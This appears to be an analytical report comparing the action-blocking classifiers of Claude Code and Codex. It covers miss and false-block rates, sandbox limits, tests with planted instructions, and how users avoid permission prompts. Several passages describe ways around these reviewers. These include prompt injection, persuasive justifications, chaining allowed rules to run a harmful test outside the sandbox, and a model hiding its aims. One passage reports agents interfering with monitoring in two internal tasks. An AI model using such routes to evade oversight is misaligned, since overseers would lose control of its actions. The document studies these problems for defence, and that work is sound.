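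| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 67% | 42% |
| Request with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

Both error rates fell together, as the argument about missing information predicts.

The added sentence helped the agent too. When the researchers reran the full tasks with the limits stated, Claude Code proposed no harmful actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But these limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers. Users would have to know their own limits and remember to write them down.

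A more capable model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the classifier's model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 harmful actions to 1, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 harmless actions. Opus refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests it received, and Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier gives no verdict.

### Adding facts from a trusted source

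Anthropic has also given the classifier more information. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by adding facts about the user's environment, along with rules on which data the agent may share and where.

One of the new facts is the state of the user's git repository. The command `git reset --hard` returns files to their last saved version and discards any changes since then. This can destroy a day's work, but it is harmless if there are no unsaved changes. Claude Code now runs `git status` before such a command to check for unsaved changes and passes the result to the classifier. Another new fact is whether a repository is public. This matters because pushing a company's code to a private repository can be routine,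 while pushing it to a public one can be a leak.

Apollo then tested the revised classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this includes gains on attacks that Anthropic had used to make the changes. Because Anthropic gives no false-block rate from before or after the changes, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better information and how much from stricter rules. The attacks were also designed to fool the classifier, so 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

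Although `git status` is itself a command with a result, adding these facts is consistent with withholding tool results because Claude Code controls the text. It runs the check itself and reports only which kinds of unsaved changes exist, so neither the agent nor the author of a web page can add an argument to the report. The agent could change the result by saving the work first, but then the reset would do less damage. In the terms of the first section, a trusted fact makes harmful and harmless actions look more different, while an agent's own justification can make them look the same.

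The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, which is often stored in the project folder, so anyone who can edit that file can add instructions the classifier will read. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read auto-mode settings stored in the same folder, because a downloaded repository could then supply its own exceptions.

Withholding tool results can still make a blocker miss harmful actions. Yang and colleagues measured this by giving several language models the same checking instructions. When the requests stated the limits, the models missed 60% of the harmful job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them, because a command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show who owns the job. When the requests didn't state the limits, tool results didn't reduce misses overall, because knowing the owner doesn't help if nobody has said whose jobs the agent may cancel. The researchers didn't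 plant any instructions in the tool results, so the test doesn't show how much protection Anthropic would lose by including tool results.

Users can supply some of these facts without showing the classifier the full results. Claude Code lets them install a script that adds a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads the note. A company could use such notes to tell the classifier who owns each job.

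### What happens when a fact stays hidden

For facts that remain hidden, Anthropic has set defaults:

| Hidden fact | Default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this server or storage bucket belong to the user's company? | No | An entry in the settings |
| What does `rm -rf "$VAR"` delete, if the classifier can't see the variable's value? | Block the command | Writing out the exact path |
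| Would `git reset --hard` discard unsaved work? | Yes | The result of `git status`, or a specific request from the user |
| Is this repository public? | No, unless its name or host suggests it is | A statement from the user |

The first three defaults are strict and the last is lenient. The default for `rm -rf "$VAR"` is to assume the worst and block the command, which causes little disruption because the agent can run it again with the full path. Treating every repository as public could block many routine pushes of confidential code to private repositories. The first default can similarly cause false blocks, because it stops the agent from using a company's own servers until someone lists them. Anthropic recommends first listing the company's code repositories and main internal services, which it says resolves the most common false blocks.

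Most blocks are "soft", meaning the user can override them with a specific enough request. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, and neither does "you can force-push", because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

Auto mode now blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's database, even when the classifier doesn't know what it would delete. But a user who thinks the command is logical, as Grigorev did, could still override the block by specifically asking for it. The override is safe only if the user knows what the command will do.

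The classifier gives the user's instructions a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, tested auto mode by telling the agent which tool calls to make. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

Neither a request nor an exception in the settings can override a "hard" denial. By default, hard denials cover sending private data to outsiders, which nobody can undo. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials.

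### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compares auto mode with manual approval. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted dangerous commands, and the testers missed far more.

Another comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

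This is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so manual-review sessions may have involved riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't include the flagging rate for each mode.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions against Claude models. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the blocker to prevent.

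### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. It also gives a reason, which in most sessions is now the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". For some months before that, in most sessions it gave only a fixed message saying that the classifier had blocked the action. The agent can learn more about what to change from the rule's name than from the fixed message.

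Anthropic argues that this makes false blocks tolerable, since the agent usually has to retry only once after each one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended the run at that point if no user was present. According to the November documentation, it now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with other work.

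The limit of 20 affects the choice between one stage and two. An agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average with both stages, at a false-block rate of 0.4%, but after only about 235 with stage one alone, at 8.5%. Long sessions using stage one alone would therefore keep returning to the approval prompts that auto mode is meant to replace. The earlier calculation weighted every false block equally, so it probably overstates the case for stage one alone.

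Even a false-block rate of 0.4% can affect many sessions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, have included a block since mid-May, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But at that rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless.

False blocks also tend to come in groups. An agent that needs an internal server throughout a task may be blocked each time it tries to use it, and can quickly reach three blocks in a row. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Adding the server to the trusted list fixes this without making the classifier more lenient about other servers.

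## Measurements in use: OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs most commands without a model judging them first. A sandbox sets fixed limits on which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network, and the agent acts freely within those limits. To go beyond them, it must ask for approval. With Auto-review, released in April 2026, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user.

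### What the sandbox settles without judgement

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, the agent can read files but can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and has no network access. Users can change these limits, which Codex enforces on macOS, Linux and Windows (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). Under the default limits, a script running inside the sandbox can't upload a file or delete another project, so nobody has to read the script to rule out those actions.

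The sandbox doesn't distinguish the two Makefiles either, but it limits the damage from the harmful one. Codex would run `make clean` without review in both workspaces because the command only touches the project folder, so there would be no false block in workspace B. In workspace A, the recipe would delete `src/` but fail to delete `.git/`, which the sandbox makes read-only. The user could then restore the source code from the project's history, losing only uncommitted work.

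Without a sandbox, the choice is much worse. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent run everything.

Fixed limits also stop harmless work, such as downloading a software library, so operators add exceptions. OpenAI (2026) describes its exceptions in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Agents used by OpenAI staff can run some read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as `kubectl get`, which lists what is running on a server cluster. They can reach OpenAI's own websites without approval, need approval for unfamiliar addresses, and cannot reach pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site.

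### How Auto-review handles a request

The reviewer decides whether to allow commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to outside tools that require approval, and the agent's first visit to a website. It reads the exact action proposed and a shortened record of the session, which includes the agent's visible messages and tool results.

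In the version OpenAI documented before August 2026, the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. It can approve a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them.

After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and must either continue in a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row end the agent's current turn, as do ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code's limit is 20 blocks over a whole session, so scattered false blocks eventually trigger it if the session is long. In Codex, they would have to make up a fifth of the last 50 reviews.

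Codex doesn't run an action if its review times out, fails or returns an unreadable answer. After a time-out, Codex tells the agent that the time-out isn't proof of danger. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found the same behaviour in the code. This behaviour applies worst-case blocking to the reviewer's own failures, so an outage would stop every harmless request that needed review.

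A user can approve a denied action by selecting it from a list of recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, which is reviewed again. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

### Following 10,000 actions

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate OpenAI's internal use with these counts:

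| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced this to three interruptions, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. These ratios depend on the kind of work and how the operator sets up the sandbox.

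OpenAI also gives an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which counts actions inside the sandbox as approved. Most of that rate comes from the sandbox, since a reviewer that denied all 720 requests would still score 92.8%.

Even if all seven denied actions were harmless, Auto-review would have wrongly blocked only about 1% of the actions it reviewed. The counts don't put a similar limit on missed harms, because any of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones could have been harmful.

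Reviewing fewer actions also makes each denial more likely to be correct, if harmful actions tend to cross the sandbox boundary. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and has to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer denies 90% of harmful actions and 0.9% of harmless ones. If it reviewed all 10,000 actions, it would wrongly deny about 90, and about 1% of its denials would be correct. If it reviewed only the 720 that cross the boundary, it would wrongly deny six or seven, and about 12% of its denials would be correct. The improvement comes from the sandbox removing most harmless actions from review, since the reviewer's judgment is the same in both cases.

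### What the 99.1% approval rate measures

Trębacz and colleagues tested how often Auto-review needlessly blocks actions, using requests that users had approved in OpenAI's own Codex sessions in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests.

The remaining 0.9% may include harmful actions that Auto-review was right to deny, because a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many do so by reflex.

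Suppose the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions. If one in 1,000 of the approved requests was harmful, about a tenth of its denials were correct, and if one in 100 was harmful, every denial could have been correct. The false-block rate on these requests could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%. Someone would have to investigate the denied actions to narrow that range.

The test also leaves out requests that users refused. Those would have been informative, because a person who interrupts their work to refuse a request has probably noticed something wrong.

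### What the synthetic tests measure

OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so Trębacz and colleagues used a mix of existing and synthetic cases. An action is "overeager" if it goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
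| Planted instructions: running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Planted instructions: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard): whole runs | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The 99.3% in OpenAI's main results covers only three types of attack. The 90.2% for all types is in a footnote, according to which most of the misses were cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed. If they were right, some labels were wrong and the real miss rate on this test is lower. But rechecking only the misses can only lower the miss rate, not raise it, so a fair correction would also recheck the cases the reviewer caught.

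The MonitoringBench figure uses an easier standard, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would catch about 18% of 20-action runs. The rejection could also fall on a harmless step or come after the damage.

None of these rates directly measures the miss rate in daily use. How close they come to it depends on how closely the test cases resemble the harmful actions that real agents propose. A synthetic case might have an agent delete a database called "production", while a real agent might delete one identified only by a number. Elkan's correction for a different base rate doesn't solve this, because it assumes that harmful actions look the same in both settings. OpenAI also gives no case counts, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

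### Harm that no one reviews

Auto-review can't catch harm inside the sandbox, where an agent can delete a day's uncommitted work or introduce a serious bug without asking anyone. The more folders the agent may write to, the more work is at risk. OpenAI advises adding only narrow exceptions, but the settings it published for its own staff make the whole `~/development` folder writable, which lets an agent working on one project change the others stored there.

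Exceptions can also combine to let a harmful action skip review. OpenAI recommends rules that allow precise commands, such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, over a rule that allows every Python command. But with a rule allowing `cargo test`, the agent could add a harmful test inside the sandbox and then run it outside, and neither step would go to the reviewer.

Even when an action crosses the boundary, the reviewer may lack a fact needed to judge it. The PocketOS deletion was a network request, so under Codex's default settings it would have gone to review. The reviewer would have needed information about the token's permissions to recognise the danger.

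Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make its request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on other methods to guard against such models, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

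By October 2026, OpenAI required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex. After agents interfered with monitoring in two internal tasks, it had also revised the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

### Comparison with Claude Code's classifier

The two products send different actions to their reviewers and show them different evidence:

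| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Command that changes only project files | Reviewed, unless a rule allows it | Runs in the sandbox without review |
| Command that needs the network | Reviewed, unless a rule allows it | Reviewed, unless a rule or setting allows it |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld from the reviewer | Shown |
| Tool results | Withheld, apart from selected facts | Shown |
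| Reviewer can inspect a script itself | No | Yes, but rarely does |

Claude Code offers a sandbox too, but Barbaste and colleagues found that users have to turn it on.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, draws the same contrast between what the two reviewers see. When an agent asks to run a deployment script it has already read, the Codex reviewer may see the script's text, while Claude Code's classifier sees only the command. But the Codex reviewer is also exposed to the planted instructions and persuasive explanations that Anthropic keeps from its classifier.

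The published error rates can't show which reviewer is better because they use different denominators. Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4% is a share of all tool calls in a sample. OpenAI's figure of at most 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, which exclude the easy cases. Auto-review's denials make up only 0.07% of all actions. Auto-review therefore looks more than twice as disruptive as Anthropic's auto mode if we use the 0.9% figure, but less than a fifth as disruptive if we use the 0.07% figure.

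The miss rates aren't directly comparable either. Auto mode's 17% comes from 52 real incidents and Auto-review's 9.7% from synthetic ones, and neither includes harm from actions that skip review. A fair ranking would require running both products on the same tasks and counting all the harm and unfinished work.

### An outside test of planted instructions

Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, which covered only planted instructions. The testers used the versions available on 17 July 2026 and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took an action, such as leaking data or committing fraud, that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test.

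In Codex's Full Access mode, which has no sandbox and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded (42 of 720 attempts), so the sandbox and reviewer together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so most of the gap between the products comes from the models rather than their blockers.

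The 5.83% isn't the reviewer's miss rate either. The agents used browser tools that Trajectory Labs built, and Auto-review checks calls to such tools only when their labels or settings require approval. Anthropic doesn't report how many successful attacks went through the reviewer. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models.

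The attackers had tuned their instructions against an older Claude model, not OpenAI's. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

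## Studies of users: what too many stops lead people to do

The formula gives every false block a fixed loss *B*, such as a minute of someone's time. It leaves out how people react to many stops. They may approve requests without reading them, write rules that let most commands through, or switch the blocker off, and so also lose protection against harmful actions.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

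Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command when they have to approve every command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

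The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Asking them to check everything the classifier let through would have lowered its miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

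Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like fatigue, but testers already missed about 83% near the start, so prompts within the session explain only a small part of the gap between them and the classifier. Testers may, however, have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

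The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. A developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this study. A tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the result is weak evidence about cases like the two Makefiles, where the text doesn't reveal the danger.

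### How people avoid the prompts

The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's usage records doesn't prove that Claude Code users are careless. If only one prompt in 1,000 concerned a harmful action, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9%. Users accept only 61% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what they approve. But they often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger.

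People's settings are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

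At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines very different choices, since it includes anyone who once stopped the prompts for a harmless test command. A clearer sign is that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, though some of those may have run in disposable containers, where skipping the checks does little harm.

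Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users but give no percentages. Some users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox, and others approve commands they don't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of the agent with no restrictions.

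Of the 290 public reports of problems that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. In one, a user of the Cursor programming agent turned off its protection against deletions so that it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Since the collection contains only reports of problems, it can't show how often skipping approval leads to problems.

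A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts without removing the protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when commands could run unprompted inside a sandbox. But Zhong and colleagues found that some sandboxes blocked test suites and project builds. The agent then repeatedly asked to run commands outside the sandbox, which pushed users to disable the sandbox.

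### How selection could explain the flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which seems to confirm that manual approval protects people poorly. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

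But users chose the mode themselves, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every call himself when a session can change the company's live servers.

This kind of choice could produce the whole gap. Suppose that serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live servers and in no others, whichever mode the user picks. If 63% of flagged manual sessions and 24% of flagged auto mode sessions involve live servers, the harm rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevents no harm.

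The flagging itself could have the same effect. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode and 10 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are again 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often just because some of them run all night. Selection could also hide a larger benefit from auto mode. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and could settle the question by assigning modes at random.

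### What developers report

Researchers outside the companies have asked developers how they handle permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster.

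About 77% of these people said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a blocker's operator could ask only about those actions. But people may overestimate their own care. Nearly half of this sample said they read requests carefully, while Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, even when they were fresh.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven types of agent action. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

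Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). This second difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

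Neither survey used a random sample of developers, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. But together they suggest that warning people about the danger will not be enough to make them read every prompt.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts, as they would if too many prompts were the only problem. Each of 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

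One group approved every action. In the second, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group wrote a rule for each of four categories, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never":

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
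| Model, then participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Participants who saw fewer prompts were no more careful with them. In the second group, 7 of every 10 prompts concerned an unrequested action, and people approved almost half of those. The third group did worst. They put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked for.

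The third group's approval rate covers only the actions its rules sent back for a decision, so it may leave out people who would have refused. This can't easily explain the whole difference. In that group, 19 of the 31 people asked about the lounge pass approved it. If the other four had all refused, the rate would still have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked about every action.

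A day of 18 actions is too short to show the decline that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts. Participants in this study also blocked a much larger share of bad actions than those in Anthropic's study. The descriptions were in plain language and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had reason to expect trouble. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which factor mattered most.

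What a prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary prompt hides the problem. The researchers compared four versions of the prompt:

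| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The sum of the two error rates fell from 63% to 38%, so people benefit from being given the missing fact, just as a classifier does. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance.

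The better prompt took twice as long to answer. A developer who gave 33 seconds to each of 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if the blocker asks rarely. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, and they might not have kept up this effort if nearly every request had been harmless.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

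Hospitals have dealt with the problem of too many warnings for longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors can usually override the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Override rates can be high even for warnings about severe danger. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions.

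Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug or the doctor planned to monitor the effects. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as proof of fatigue or unsafe care. The same caution applies to the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. However, all five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at injuries from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries.

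Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined why clinicians ignore alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. The likelihood also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when the clinic introduced a new reminder, clinicians' acceptance of it didn't decline over the following months.

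The number of alerts and how often they repeat therefore seem to matter more than how long people have been seeing a particular alert. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only six new reminders. The study also compares clinicians who received different numbers of alerts and who may differ in other ways. If the pattern holds for action blockers, not repeating a question would help more than rewording the prompt to make it look new.

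*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse and breathing, found that staff ignored frequent alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse. In some hospitals, staff disabled alarms because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses.

When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, security teams usually narrow it instead of switching it off. An analyst adds an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a certain program or folder. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced these exclusions through nine years of a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added.

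Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it, but nobody is responsible for checking whether it is still needed. Attackers can also exploit exclusions. A program without special privileges could qualify for 64.1% of those based on a file's location or name just by choosing the right file name. Clicking "don't ask again" can create the same kind of vulnerability.

### How far refusals by chat models carry over

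Over-refusal, in which a chat model or its safeguards refuse a harmless request, is also a false positive that annoys users. But over-refusal rates can't be used to estimate how disruptive an action blocker would be, because an agent makes many more requests than a person does. Suppose both systems wrongly stop 0.5% of harmless requests, and each error is independent of the others. Someone who sends a chat model 20 harmless messages has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, while an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 63% chance of at least one block.

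A blocked action may bother a user less than a chat model's refusal, since the agent can often find another route without help. But the same amount of annoyance is more dangerous with an action blocker. A programmer can often turn the blocker off with one setting, and the agent then keeps its access to the programmer's files and passwords. Someone whose question a chat model refuses can reword it or try another product, but most hosted chat services don't let users remove the safeguards.

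### When a stricter blocker lets more harm through

We can use Anthropic's March error rates to estimate what share of users would have to switch off a strict blocker before it let through more harmful actions than a lenient one. The two-stage classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The first stage alone, which is stricter, missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

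Suppose that 1,000 users each have an agent that proposes 10 harmful actions over a year, and that they all keep the two-stage classifier on. It misses 1,700 of the 10,000 harmful actions. With the stricter blocker, the total depends on how many people turn it off and so lose all protection:

| Users who turn it off | Missed while it is on | Allowed because it is off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 0 | 660 |
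| 50 (5%) | 627 | 500 | 1,127 |
| 111 (11.1%) | 587 | 1,110 | 1,697 |
| 250 (25%) | 495 | 2,500 | 2,995 |

The stricter blocker lets more harm through once slightly more than 11% of users turn it off. In general, if the lenient blocker has a miss rate of *m* and the strict one a miss rate of *n*, the strict one does worse when the share of users who turn it off exceeds

(*m* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

If a worst-case blocker misses nothing, *n* is 0 and the limit is *m*. Even that blocker would do worse than the two-stage classifier if more than 17% of users switched it off.

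Some users might turn off the lenient blocker too. The 11% then applies only to those who would have kept it. If 5% of users would turn off either blocker, the stricter one does worse once about 15.6% of all users turn it off. Users might return to manual approval instead of turning off all checks. If they then caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the 11% limit would rise to 13%.

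The limit can be considerably lower when heavy users are the ones who switch the blocker off. They have the most reason to do so because they meet the most false blocks, and their agents have the most opportunities to do harm. If the users who switch it off run three times as many actions as other users, with the same proportion of harmful ones, the stricter blocker does worse once 4% of users have switched it off.

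These limits are as rough as the miss rates used to calculate them. Nobody has published how many people would turn off the first stage if Anthropic used it alone. Checks were off at the start of 25% of sessions, which suggests that more than 11% of people could turn it off. But the 25% isn't a forecast, because it counts sessions instead of users, and many of the people who started with checks off were avoiding a system that asked them about far more than 8.5% of actions.

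A company can stop employees from switching the blocker off by fixing the setting for everyone. The stricter blocker then keeps its advantage unless people move the work to another tool. The company could also limit the annoyance by using both stages for everything except commands that could destroy production data, which would go through the first stage alone. Suppose such commands make up 2% of harmless actions. If the error rates are the same for both kinds of action, users would meet about 56 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions. That is far fewer than the 850 they would meet if the company used only the first stage, and close enough to the 40 they would meet if it used both stages for everything that they would have little more reason to turn the blocker off.
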